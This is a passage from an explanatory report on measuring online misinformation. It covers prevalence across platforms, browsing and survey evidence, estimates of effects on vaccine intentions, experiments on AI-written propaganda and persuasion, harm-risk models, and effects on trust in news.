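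TikTok's second-wave estimate of 25.0% falls inside the wider first-wave interval. There could still have been a real increase, because the same unrepresentative search terms would tend to push both estimates in the same direction. Uncertainty about search terms is therefore a bigger problem for measuring the level of mis/disinformation on TikTok than for judging whether it rose.

The choice of denominator changed the figure even more than the search terms did. When Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by all the posts that fact-checkers had labelled, including borderline, abusive and irrelevant ones, the first-wave figure for TikTok fell from 20.1% to 11.2%. Both figures describe posts found by searching for contested subjects, not everything people watch on TikTok.

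### Why low-credibility accounts get more engagement

Science Feedback also compared accounts that repeatedly post mis/disinformation with accounts that almost always post credible information. It divided the likes, comments and shares on each post by the account's number of followers. Low-credibility accounts got more interactions per follower on every platform except LinkedIn, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. Science Feedback calls this advantage the "misinformation premium", using "misinformation" for all false or misleading content.

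The ratios in the table come from dividing Science Feedback's published averages. Science Feedback itself reports slightly higher ratios for Facebook (about 9) and Instagram (about 4).

| Platform | Interactions per post per 1,000 followers, low-credibility | The same, high-credibility | Ratio | Ratio among accounts of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.0 | 0.70 | 11.4 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
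| X | 11.9 | 1.26 | 9.4 | 2.8 to 28.5 |
| Facebook | 4.8 | 0.62 | 7.7 | 4.2 to 8.1 |
| Instagram | 13.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 4.6 |
| TikTok | 27 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| LinkedIn | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The last column matters because small accounts of every kind tend to get more interactions per follower, and low-credibility accounts are usually smaller. On YouTube, low-credibility channels averaged 440,000 subscribers, compared with 1.5 million for credible ones. Science Feedback therefore grouped accounts into up to four bands by follower count and compared them within each band.

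The engagement advantage over credible accounts remained on YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram, though on YouTube it was much smaller than the overall ratio of 11. On TikTok it remained in only one of the four bands, the largest accounts. On LinkedIn, the credible accounts did better in both bands. TikTok therefore has the highest prevalence but one of the smallest engagement advantages.

Science Feedback treats the higher engagement with low-credibility accounts as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading content. That is possible, since platforms often promote posts that attract reactions. But some followers of these accounts may be keener to react, and a newspaper that posts dozens of routine stories a day will get few comments on most of them. Engagement figures alone can't separate these explanations.

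On YouTube and X, interaction counts exaggerate the difference in audience between low-credibility and credible accounts. Low-credibility accounts got about five times as many views per post per follower as credible ones, roughly half the advantage they had in interactions. On TikTok, the ratio was about two for both views and interactions.

The advantage on X rose from about 4 in the first wave to about 10 in the second. However, the team couldn't retrieve older posts from X for its list of the most-viewed accounts, so it used posts from January 2026 instead of October 2025. Low-credibility accounts on X were also gaining followers faster than credible ones, at 1.4% a month compared with 0.4%. On TikTok, credible accounts were growing faster, at 4.3% a month compared with 1.6% for low-credibility accounts.

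### What people's browsing shows

SIMODS counts views but can't tell whose they are. A browsing panel can, because its members let researchers record which pages they visit.

*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) recorded more than 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults and found that 26.2% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site before the election. An earlier study had put the figure at 44.3% in 2016. The decline is more convincing because the 2020 study used a longer list of untrustworthy sites (1,796, compared with 490) and included browsing on phones, both of which should have increased the number of visits it found.

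People who visited any of these sites in 2020 did so 22.8 times on average. Across the whole panel, that is about six of each person's roughly 6,500 visits, or 0.1%. The same data can therefore support a headline that a quarter of Americans visited untrustworthy sites or one that such sites received one visit in a thousand.

The decline was also uneven. Moore and colleagues found no significant change among the tenth of people with the most conservative news diets, 85.2% of whom had visited an untrustworthy site in 2016. The share of visits to untrustworthy sites that came from Facebook fell from 15.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2020. These results cover websites during the 2016 and 2020 American elections, so they can't show how much false content people see in today's video feeds.

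More recently, Ben Lyons and colleagues studied health content by following more than 1,000 American adults for four weeks and recording about 9 million web addresses, including 500,000 YouTube videos. The University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* reports that only 13% of participants visited a low-credibility health site and that such sites received 3% of visits to health websites.

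*Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* tracked browsing in late 2023 and found that low-credibility videos made up about 10% of health views on YouTube, according to a summary of the study. SIMODS found a similar share on YouTube, 12.3%. The match is partly luck, because the two studies cover different countries and subjects and judge videos differently. But both measured YouTube itself and used videos on related subjects as the denominator. A browsing study can produce a figure close to the European one when its denominator is similar.

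The top 1% of participants accounted for 37% of the exposure that Lyons and colleagues recorded, and the top 10% accounted for 77%. Participants visited low-credibility health sites an average of 0.5 times, but one person made 122 visits. Adults over 60 were more likely than young adults to visit these sites, even after the researchers adjusted for how much health content each person viewed. On YouTube, older people saw no more low-credibility health videos than younger people did, but these videos made up a larger share of the health videos older people watched.

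Most visits to low-credibility health sites came from other low-credibility sites, and few came from search engines or social media. This suggests that people were seeking the material out or following links among familiar sites. We can infer little from this about TikTok, where the next video appears without anyone searching for it.

Panels have other gaps. People who let a company record their browsing may differ from those who refuse, and a record of web addresses usually leaves out what people see inside an app. Most panel studies also rate whole websites, which has the drawbacks of any source rating. Budak and colleagues point out that the lists of untrustworthy sites are incomplete.

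### What people say they see

Surveys produce much higher figures. Statistics Canada's *Shifting perceptions of misinformation in Canada* (2026) reports that in 2025, 80% of Canadians at least once a month saw online news or information that they suspected was misleading, false or inaccurate.

The Canadian figure is a share of people, and it takes little exposure for a person to be counted. On the invented platform, misleading posts make up 25% of public-affairs views but 2.5% of all views, because only a tenth of views concern public affairs. Someone who views 100 posts a day would then see about 75 misleading ones a month. If the heaviest tenth of users account for 80% of misleading views, the others still see about 17 each on average. Even if only 0.1% of the feed were misleading and exposure were equal, each person would see three a month. The Canadian figure is therefore compatible with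 either a very low prevalence or a fairly high one.

The survey also measures suspicion. Statistics Canada warns that someone who reports seeing little false content may visit reputable sites or may just fail to notice it. Among people with less than a high school education, 75% reported seeing it regularly, a smaller share than in the population as a whole. This could equally mean that they see less of it or that they recognise less of it. People can also mistakenly suspect accurate reporting.

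van der Meer and Hameleers (2026), in *Is Misinformation All Around Us?*, tested what people have in mind by asking 1,396 people in the United States and the Netherlands for links to misinformation and to credible information. Respondents stretched the word "misinformation" beyond false content to include biased and politically motivated information. They also pointed more often to mainstream, widely available sources, such as partisan news outlets and social media, than to fringe or extremist ones.

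*Everyday encounters with misinformation online*, an Australian diary study by Hourigan, Thomson and colleagues, let participants decide for themselves what was false, misleading or untrustworthy. In mid-2024, 55 adults spent a week at a time recording what they saw online and explaining whether they trusted it, producing 1,564 examples. The researchers analysed 322 items that participants had distrusted. News outlets were the source of 62% of these items, and participants often complained about clickbait headlines, sensationalism and bias.

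The researchers then checked a tenth of the flagged claims. According to *Everyday encounters with misinformation online*, only 9% were objectively false or misleading. Another 28% were impossible to settle, and 25% contained nothing that could be checked. The remaining 38% were presumably accurate.

The 9% figure is imprecise. If the researchers checked a tenth of the 322 items, it represents about three claims out of 32, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 24%. The participants were also a small group selected by the researchers, so they can't represent all Australians. Even at 24%, most of what the participants flagged would not be demonstrably false. Some of their complaints may still have been fair, since a headline can be irritating and badly matched to its article without being false.

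Some survey answers are too high for any change of denominator to explain. Hameleers and van der Meer, in *Misinformation according to news audiences*, report that news users in several countries believe about half of all the information they see is misinformation. That is twice the SIMODS figure for TikTok, the worst of six platforms, and the SIMODS figure covers only contested subjects. If people are counting only false content, most of them greatly overestimate it, as Stroud (2026) also argues. If they are counting everything they find biased or annoying, half is easier to understand, but then the answer is mainly evidence of how much they trust the news.

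### The dispute over how much there is

Budak and colleagues conclude that false content is a small part of what people see and that a narrow fringe sees most of it. They still want platforms held accountable for what the heaviest consumers see, because they think the risk of harm is greatest there. They also warn that the problem may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, in countries that have been studied less.

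Other researchers think this understates the problem. Science Feedback cites, as a counterpart to their review, an article by Ecker and colleagues in the same journal, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. Part of the dispute is about how false content affects people, which requires a different kind of evidence. The dispute about quantity is partly over which denominator to use and partly over facts.

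The figures of 0.1% of a media diet and 25% of TikTok posts differ mostly because they have different denominators. Someone could watch TikTok for ten minutes a day, see a misleading post in every session, and still have a media diet made up almost entirely of television drama and accurate news. Experts advising on the EU's measurements wanted a comparison with "content on similar topics", and SIMODS followed that advice. Budak and colleagues prefer a much wider comparison because they are answering people who claim that false content floods the public. Both denominators suit their purposes, but the 25% is not a share of everything on TikTok, and the 0.1% does not show that TikTok's health videos are reliable.

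The two sides also differ over what to count in the numerator. Many of the studies in the review count visits to websites listed as unreliable, so they leave out accurate stories that reliable newspapers publish under misleading headlines. SIMODS can include such stories as borderline, and borderline posts are the main reason its TikTok figure rises to 43%. Science Feedback defends counting them by citing research on vaccines, in which accurate but deceptive content was much more common than content that fact-checkers had flagged. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but researchers can measure how common such content is.

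Other disagreements are about facts that nobody has established, such as how much false content people see inside apps. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies they rely on lack this data, and much of their evidence dates from 2016 to 2021. The fake doctors on TikTok and YouTube would hardly appear in it. SIMODS covers content inside the platforms, but only on selected subjects, so it can't provide the total amount people see either.

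It is also unclear whether a few people account for most views of false content in video feeds. There is strong evidence of such concentration for websites, links on Twitter and extremist YouTube channels. For those YouTube channels, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure in late 2020. People usually choose which websites to visit and which accounts to follow, but a video feed can also recommend posts from strangers. This might spread misleading posts more evenly, or it might concentrate them further among people who have watched similar ones. SIMODS has no data on individual viewers, so its figures are consistent with either possibility.

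The role of algorithms is a third factual question. Budak and colleagues read studies as showing that algorithms, on average, push people towards more moderate content and offer extreme content mainly to those who have looked for it. Science Feedback takes the higher engagement that low-credibility accounts get as evidence that algorithms amplify them. The studies that Budak and colleagues cite address algorithms more directly, but many are several years old and don't cover TikTok. Science Feedback's engagement figures are recent, but they can't show what caused the engagement.

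The evidence so far suggests that Budak and colleagues are right that most people rarely visit untrustworthy websites. Their conclusion is much less secure for short videos. If the invented platform resembles a real one, misleading posts could make up a small share of a feed and most people could still see one every few days.

### The data that platforms withhold

The platforms could settle several of these questions, because they know how many views every post received and which accounts viewed it. A random sample of views would give the prevalence in everything people see, without search terms. Anonymous totals per user would show how concentrated the exposure is. Science Feedback and Budak and colleagues both call for more data from platforms. Budak and colleagues also want experiments that change what a platform shows people, to find out what its algorithms do.

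Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers who study risks to society a route to platforms' public data. On 19 December 2024, the SIMODS team used it to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. Science Feedback gives this account of the others:

- X refused on 9 January 2025, saying that the project didn't meet the law's requirements on systemic risk. The team appealed eight days later and applied again for the second wave, but had received no reply by February 2026.
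- TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research APIs. Researchers can use these to search by keyword or date, but can't draw a random sample from the whole platform.
- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, didn't provide a sample. The team used its Content Library, where downloads cover only larger or verified accounts. Facebook pages needed at least 15,000 likes or followers, for example, so a false post from a small page could not enter the sample however many people saw it.

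On 12 January 2026, the team also asked all six platforms how much money particular accounts earned. None had answered by the time Science Feedback published its report.

Privacy is a reasonable ground for platforms to withhold records of what each person watched, but a much weaker one for withholding a random sample of public posts. LinkedIn provided up to 400,000 such posts per language.

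## Measuring effects on beliefs and behaviour

To estimate the harm done by deceptive content, researchers need to know how much each exposure changes people's beliefs or behaviour, as well as how many people saw it. Even complete viewing records from every platform would only give them the audience figure.

### The basic calculation

The simplest estimate multiplies two numbers:

Total effect = people reached × average change per person

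The average effect of an item is the average difference in beliefs or behaviour between people who saw it and similar people who didn't. Researchers usually measure it in an experiment, by showing the item to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with those of the other participants. Comparing viewers with non-viewers outside an experiment can mislead, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. For example, people who watch anti-vaccine videos were probably already wary of vaccines.

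Suppose 10,000 people see a false post about microchips in a vaccine, and it lowers the share of them who intend to get vaccinated by five percentage points. Suppose also that a million people see an accurate but alarming headline about a death after vaccination, and it lowers the share by half a percentage point.

| | False post | Alarming headline |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
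| Fall in intention to get vaccinated | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| People who change their minds | 500 | 5,000 |
| Still affected a month later, if 40% of the effect lasts | 200 | 2,000 |
| Go unvaccinated, if half of those act on it | 100 | 1,000 |

The headline does ten times as much damage because it reaches 100 times as many people. In the last two rows, both totals fall by 80% but their ratio stays the same. If effects fade at similar rates, comparing two items can be more reliable than estimating the total for either.

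Some of the people an item reaches already hold the view it promotes, so it can't change their minds. If half the viewers of the false post had already decided against vaccination, the post could put off only people in the other half, and the 500 would fall to about 250. This matters most when the audience is already committed, as the audiences of many untrustworthy websites seem to be.

View counts also don't distinguish one person who sees ten posts from ten people who see one each. The tenth post may add little, since a person can only change their mind so far. But repetition can also make a claim seem truer, which *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes as the "illusory truth effect". Some campaigns exploit this by posting one message from many accounts, and AI can now reword each copy.

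Average effects don't show how much it matters who believes a claim. In 2000, very few South Africans knew of the biologist Peter Duesberg's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, so a calculation based on the size of his audience would have predicted almost no harm. But President Thabo Mbeki knew of the theory and changed the country's health policy as a result. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe the consequences for public health as disastrous.

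Small effects are also hard to measure. If about half of people intend to get vaccinated, an experiment with 5,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about two percentage points, four times the headline's effect. Reducing the margin to half a point would take roughly 80,000 people per group. Yet in the example, the headline with this small effect does more harm because a million people read it.

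### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this approach to Covid vaccines in a 2024 paper in the journal Science. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method:

1. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured the effect on people's intention to get vaccinated.
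2. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. One quality reliably predicted the effect, which was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.
3. The researchers used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
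4. They combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

Predicting effects from a headline's qualities avoids the need for a huge experiment on every link, but it means that most of the 13,206 effects are predictions. This includes the effects of the links with the largest audiences, unless they were among the 130 tested.

The links had 2.7 billion views in total. The figures in the table come from *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

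| | Flagged as false by fact-checkers | Unflagged but sceptical of vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of each view | Larger | Smaller |
| Fall in intention per US Facebook user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

The estimated effect of the unflagged stories was about 46 times that of the flagged ones. The estimate for flagged stories can be roughly checked from their views. False claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points among people who saw them. The flagged stories had 8.7 million views, or about one for every 27 of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. Dividing 1.5 by 27 gives an average drop of just under 0.06 points per user.

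The most-viewed link, a Chicago Tribune story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", had 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The Tribune acknowledged in the article that the cause of death was uncertain, but presumably most people who scrolled past the headline never read that far. Unlike "Dewey Defeats Truman", the headline contained no false statement, though in both cases there is no sign that the Tribune meant to deceive anyone.

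The 46-fold ratio compares unflagged links with flagged ones, not true stories with false ones. Fact-checkers examine only a small share of links, so the unflagged group must include some unchecked falsehoods. Sites rated low-credibility received 5.1% of all views, compared with 0.3% for flagged links. Facebook also limited the spread of links that fact-checkers had rated false, so flagged links may have had a small audience partly because flagging worked.

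A fall in intention to get vaccinated also doesn't prove that anyone was misled. An accurate, carefully written report of a real side effect would make some readers less willing to get vaccinated too, and the calculation would count that as damage. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand suggest a better test, which is to identify misleading content by measuring its effect on relevant beliefs. For the Tribune story, researchers could ask readers how likely a healthy person is to die from the vaccine and see whether the headline moved their answers further from the truth.

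Another weakness is that survey participants are asked to look at a headline, while a Facebook view may last a fraction of a second. The real effects of both kinds of link are therefore probably smaller than estimated. People's existing views may matter less than expected, since VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that the effect didn't vary significantly with participants' prior intentions.

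The researchers did not observe whether anyone got vaccinated. Their paper includes an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, Allen calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A fall of 2.28 percentage points across 233 million users equals about 5.3 million people changing their minds, so the estimate appears to allow for many people not acting on their intentions.

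The main finding is more secure than the estimate of 3 million. Even if the ratio were ten times too high, the unflagged stories would still have done more than four times as much damage as the flagged ones. But the finding covers only links on Facebook during three months of 2021. Neither side of the comparison includes false claims in videos, comments or private messages.

Later work on vaccines provides only indirect tests. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), a study of vaccine rumours in Japan, cites earlier research showing that online misinformation reduces the intention to get vaccinated and that regions with more of it have lower vaccination rates. The regional comparison measures actual vaccinations rather than intentions. However, people in regions that already distrust vaccines will probably post more rumours and get fewer vaccinations, even if the rumours change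 nobody's mind. A direct test would follow the same people's feeds and vaccination records.

### Believing, agreeing and acting

Studies of "persuasion" measure several different things, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on another.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ask whether a claim is true. | A viewer thinks turmeric lowers blood sugar. |
| Attitude | Ask for an opinion or preference. | She comes to prefer natural remedies to drugs. |
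| Intention | Ask what someone plans to do. | She plans to stop taking her diabetes medication. |
| Action | Observe what someone does. | She stops collecting her prescription. |

People can skip rows as they move down this list. The viewer might buy turmeric because it is cheap and seems harmless, without really believing the video. Or she might believe every word but keep taking her medication because her daughter insists.

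*Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* cites a randomised trial by Nyhan and colleagues, who found that corrective messages could reduce false beliefs about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to get vaccinated. Deceptive content may likewise create false beliefs without always changing what people intend to do.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether conversational AI could change people's attitudes on a range of issues and get them to take actions such as signing real petitions and donating to charity. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on actions.

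That result makes it risky to infer changes in behaviour from changes in attitude. Researchers who do this could underestimate harm as well as exaggerate it, since a message might get people to act without changing their opinions much. Signing a petition is also easy, and the same AI might have been far less successful at getting someone to abandon a medical treatment.

### Experiments with AI-made propaganda

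*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether AI could write effective propaganda. The researchers started with six short articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing. They had GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they showed some of the articles to 8,221 American adults and asked whether they agreed with the main point, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

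| What participants had read on the topic | Agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 articles, from improved prompts | 52.7% |

About a quarter of people agreed without reading anything, so the original propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, not 47. The comparison in the last row also favours GPT-3, because the researchers compared only its best articles with all of the originals.

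These effects are large, but participants had just read an article on a subject many had probably never formed a view about. Some of the articles' main points were debatable rather than false, so agreeing with them didn't always mean holding a false belief. The researchers told everyone afterwards that the articles were propaganda, so they couldn't measure how long the effects would have lasted. Goldstein and colleagues think they may have underestimated AI's potential to persuade, because models were improving and a real campaign could show people many articles.

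In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real propaganda site, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet but was part of a Russian influence operation. It helped spread an invented story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated, including members of the US Congress. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets word for word. Then its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. We know this partly because they carelessly published some of the AI's notes, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

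After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and it covered a wider range of topics. To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 Americans. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main point. The AI-written ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

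The experiment supports the view that AI let the operators produce more articles without a large loss of persuasiveness. It can't rule out a small loss, and other changes at the site may have contributed to the higher output. The researchers measured the effect on each reader but not the number of readers, so they can't calculate the total effect. Publishing 2.4 times as many articles could leave that total unchanged if the audience stayed the same. Most of the articles may also have served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published a story like the one about the yachts.

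*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade people in one-on-one conversations. The experiments involved 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of those a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

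Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The difference was 2.94 points, which implies an effect of about ten points for the conversation and seven for the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly four points. That is fairly durable for a single chat, but using the immediate effect to calculate lasting harm would more than double the estimate.

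The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Given this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

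Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate. A model that packs more claims into a conversation may make more mistakes and persuade people by the amount of evidence it seems to have, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. The models were instructed to give facts, so the result resembles bullshit in Frankfurt's sense more than lying, though readers end up misinformed either way.

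The largest models in these experiments are well behind today's. But the researchers also trained a small model that could run on a laptop to choose more persuasive replies. Its effect rose from about six points to nine, matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need the latest model to be persuasive.

Telling people that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of participants who saw a label believed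 it.

An argument can be just as good if a machine wrote it, so labelling it as AI-generated need not make it less persuasive. Evidence about such labels is less informative about labels on deepfakes, because learning that AI made a video of a politician's speech is a reason to doubt that the politician ever gave it.

A deepfake might also give people a false memory of an event. Psychologists have long known that misleading information can alter memories, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite Elizabeth Loftus's 2005 review of 30 years of research on this. To isolate the effect of the video, an experiment needs to compare people who watched the deepfake with people who read the same false story and people who saw neither. Suppose 30% of those who watched a deepfake of a speech that never happened later remember the speech taking place, compared with 25% of those who read a description of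 it and 15% of those who saw neither. Watching the deepfake would have raised the share with a false memory by 15 percentage points, but only five of those points would be due to the use of video rather than text.

### The Full Fact and Westminster harm-risk model

A fact-checker with several hundred false claims to choose from can't run an experiment on each. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) explains a model for predicting which ones could do harm. It defines harm as an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society, such as illness, violence or financial loss. False beliefs and brief emotional reactions don't count as harm.

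Cunliffe-Jones developed the model by comparing 250 false or misleading claims, some of which had contributed to harm while similar ones had not. A claim has "substantive potential" for harm only if earlier research shows that similar claims have caused that kind of harm and the evidence about the new claim passes a series of tests. Full Fact's staff applied the model to the 112 suspected AI fakes in their study with the University of Westminster. Each row in the table gives the number of items that failed at that step.

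| Question | Failed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Would believing it give someone a substantially false understanding? | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in US custody |
| Could acting on that belief cause harm? | 19 | A fake picture of a sports car that had survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Do enough people believe it? | 24 | A fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as fake |
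| Do the believers have the ability and motivation to act? | 6 | A fake video of Hurricane Melissa, which fooled people who mostly lived outside its path |

The remaining 46 items, or 41%, had substantive potential for harm. They included a false story that encouraged followers of the financial expert Martin Lewis to use a cryptocurrency platform, and a fake public health expert promoting menopause supplements. Many of the others could do harm only gradually, by adding to similar claims that people see over months or years. The study also counts a separate, broader effect on trust.

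The number of believers required depends on the harm. It takes thousands of people to hurt a large company through a boycott, but one person can carry out a violent attack. Some harms require no believers, as when a false accusation affects the mental health of a traumatised person who knows it is untrue. The model can therefore identify dangers that an average effect would hide. Nor does it count a large audience as proof of harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential to cause harm.

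Judging belief is probably the weakest step. Fact-checkers look at comments and other reactions, but people who comment may differ from the much larger number who watch without commenting. Cunliffe-Jones cites a study as evidence that online reactions are reliable indicators of belief, but judging by its title, the study is about predicting "private traits and attributes" from digital records, which is different from telling whether someone believes a particular video. When reactions are unavailable, fact-checkers consider how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to understand, how often people have heard it, how emotional it is and how credible its source seems. These factors make belief more likely but don't show how many people believe the claim.

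Different people may also reach different answers. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from CAMRI, a research institute at Westminster, describes a six-month trial on 100 claims in 2024. Outside reviewers found that the model helped fact-checkers concentrate on consequential claims, but said it was hard to apply accurately and consistently. In the later study, the team reviewed its own ratings to make them more consistent. That can reduce careless mistakes, but it doesn't show whether another team would have chosen the same 46.

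### Why potential is not observed harm

A rating of "substantive potential" means that the conditions for harm seem to be in place. One of the 46 items was a fake picture that showed a man injured in the Bondi Beach shooting smiling as a woman applied fake blood to his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse and threats. The study rated the picture as capable of triggering abuse serious enough to damage his health, but found no evidence that it had done so.

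It would therefore be wrong to report that 41% of the fakes caused harm. The figure also can't be applied to AI fakes in general, because Full Fact looks for potentially harmful claims when it decides what to check.

Nobody yet knows how often the model's predictions come true. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare them with real outcomes. For example, researchers could rate 200 claims for likely harm in advance and then investigate all of them in the same way. If harm followed 10 of the 100 claims with high ratings and 2 of the 100 with low ratings, the model would be useful for setting priorities, even though no harm followed 90% of its warnings. If harm followed 10 in each group, the ratings would be worthless. Researchers who investigated only the highly rated claims would find 10 cases of harm either way, so they couldn't tell whether the ratings were useful.

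### Showing that content caused harm

The "Pizzagate" attack is one of the clearest cases of harm from a false story. In 2016, many thousands of Americans believed that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant. That December, one believer fired a rifle inside the restaurant. Nobody was hurt, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say that false information causes an outcome if the false belief it creates is an essential factor, though not necessarily the only one. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires that no other explanation is plausible. The Pizzagate evidence comes close to that standard. The gunman told police that he had come to rescue the children, and he surrendered after searching the building and finding no children there. Without the story, he would have had no obvious reason to choose that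 restaurant.

This evidence shows that the story caused the attack, but not that any single post caused it, because the gunman could have seen the same claim in many places. It is also a poor guide to how the typical believer behaves. Only one of the many thousands of believers attacked the restaurant, so a survey experiment would almost certainly have found no effect on violence.

Most suspected harms are harder to trace. People joined the riots after the Southport attack for different reasons, and tensions had been building long before anyone posted a false name for the attacker. Even if every rioter had seen the false name, that wouldn't show how many would have stayed at home without it.

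Suppose a man with diabetes becomes seriously ill after watching videos that recommend turmeric. To blame the videos, an investigator would need evidence that he was taking his medication before he saw them and stopped afterwards. A message he sent at the time, saying he was switching to turmeric because of a doctor in one of the videos, would be much better evidence than an explanation he gave later in hospital. The investigator would also have to rule out other reasons for stopping, such as cost or side effects, and get a medical opinion on whether stopping made him ill.

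A platform could measure harm spread across a large population by showing fewer fake-doctor videos to a random group of consenting users and comparing their pharmacy records with those of other volunteers. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point in the share who kept taking their medication might require tens of thousands of volunteers with diabetes. Few universities could recruit that many, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users might.

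## Measuring effects on trust in accurate information

A fake video can do damage without fooling anyone if it makes people doubt genuine videos. Researchers often look for this effect by asking people how much they trust the news. A fall in trust is harmful when people stop believing things that are true or give up on sources that are usually right, but it can also help people. For example, Taylor Coffman's relative, who believed "Dr. John Valentine" about soaking feet in hydrogen peroxide, would have been better off trusting Instagram less.

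Studies of trust measure several different things:

| Measure | How to measure it | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in news generally | Ask whether someone trusts the media. | Hard to say without knowing which media they have in mind. |
| Trust in a given source | Ask about one newspaper, channel or platform. | An improvement, if the source is unreliable. |
| Belief in true items | Show people true headlines and ask whether they are accurate. | People are rejecting accurate information. |
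| Discernment | Subtract belief in false items from belief in true ones. | People are worse at telling true from false. |

A reader's answer to a general question about trust in the media may be a poor guide to which headlines she believes. She could lose trust in "the media" because of a television channel she never watches, and still believe everything in her local newspaper.

### A worked example

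Suppose a platform warns its readers about fake news. Before the warning, they accept 80% of true items and 40% of false ones. Afterwards, they accept 65% and 25%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 40 percentage points both times, so a study that reported only discernment would show no effect from the warning.

But suppose 95% of the items readers see are true. Out of 2,000 items, 1,900 are true and 100 are false. Before the warning, readers judge 1,520 of the true items and 60 of the false ones correctly, or 79% of the total. After the warning, they judge 1,235 of the true items and 75 of the false ones correctly, or 65.5%. They reject 15 more false items than before, but also 285 more true ones.

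| Share of items that are true | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 65.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 64% | 73% |

This warning helps only if most of the items are false, as they might be in a fact-checker's set of suspicious posts. Even in the second row, where a quarter of the items are false, readers make more mistakes after the warning than before.

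Every mistake counts equally in the percentages, but believing a false claim about insulin may do far more damage than doubting a true story about football. Where 95% of items are true, the warning would still be worth giving if believing a false item were more than 19 times as bad as doubting a true one.

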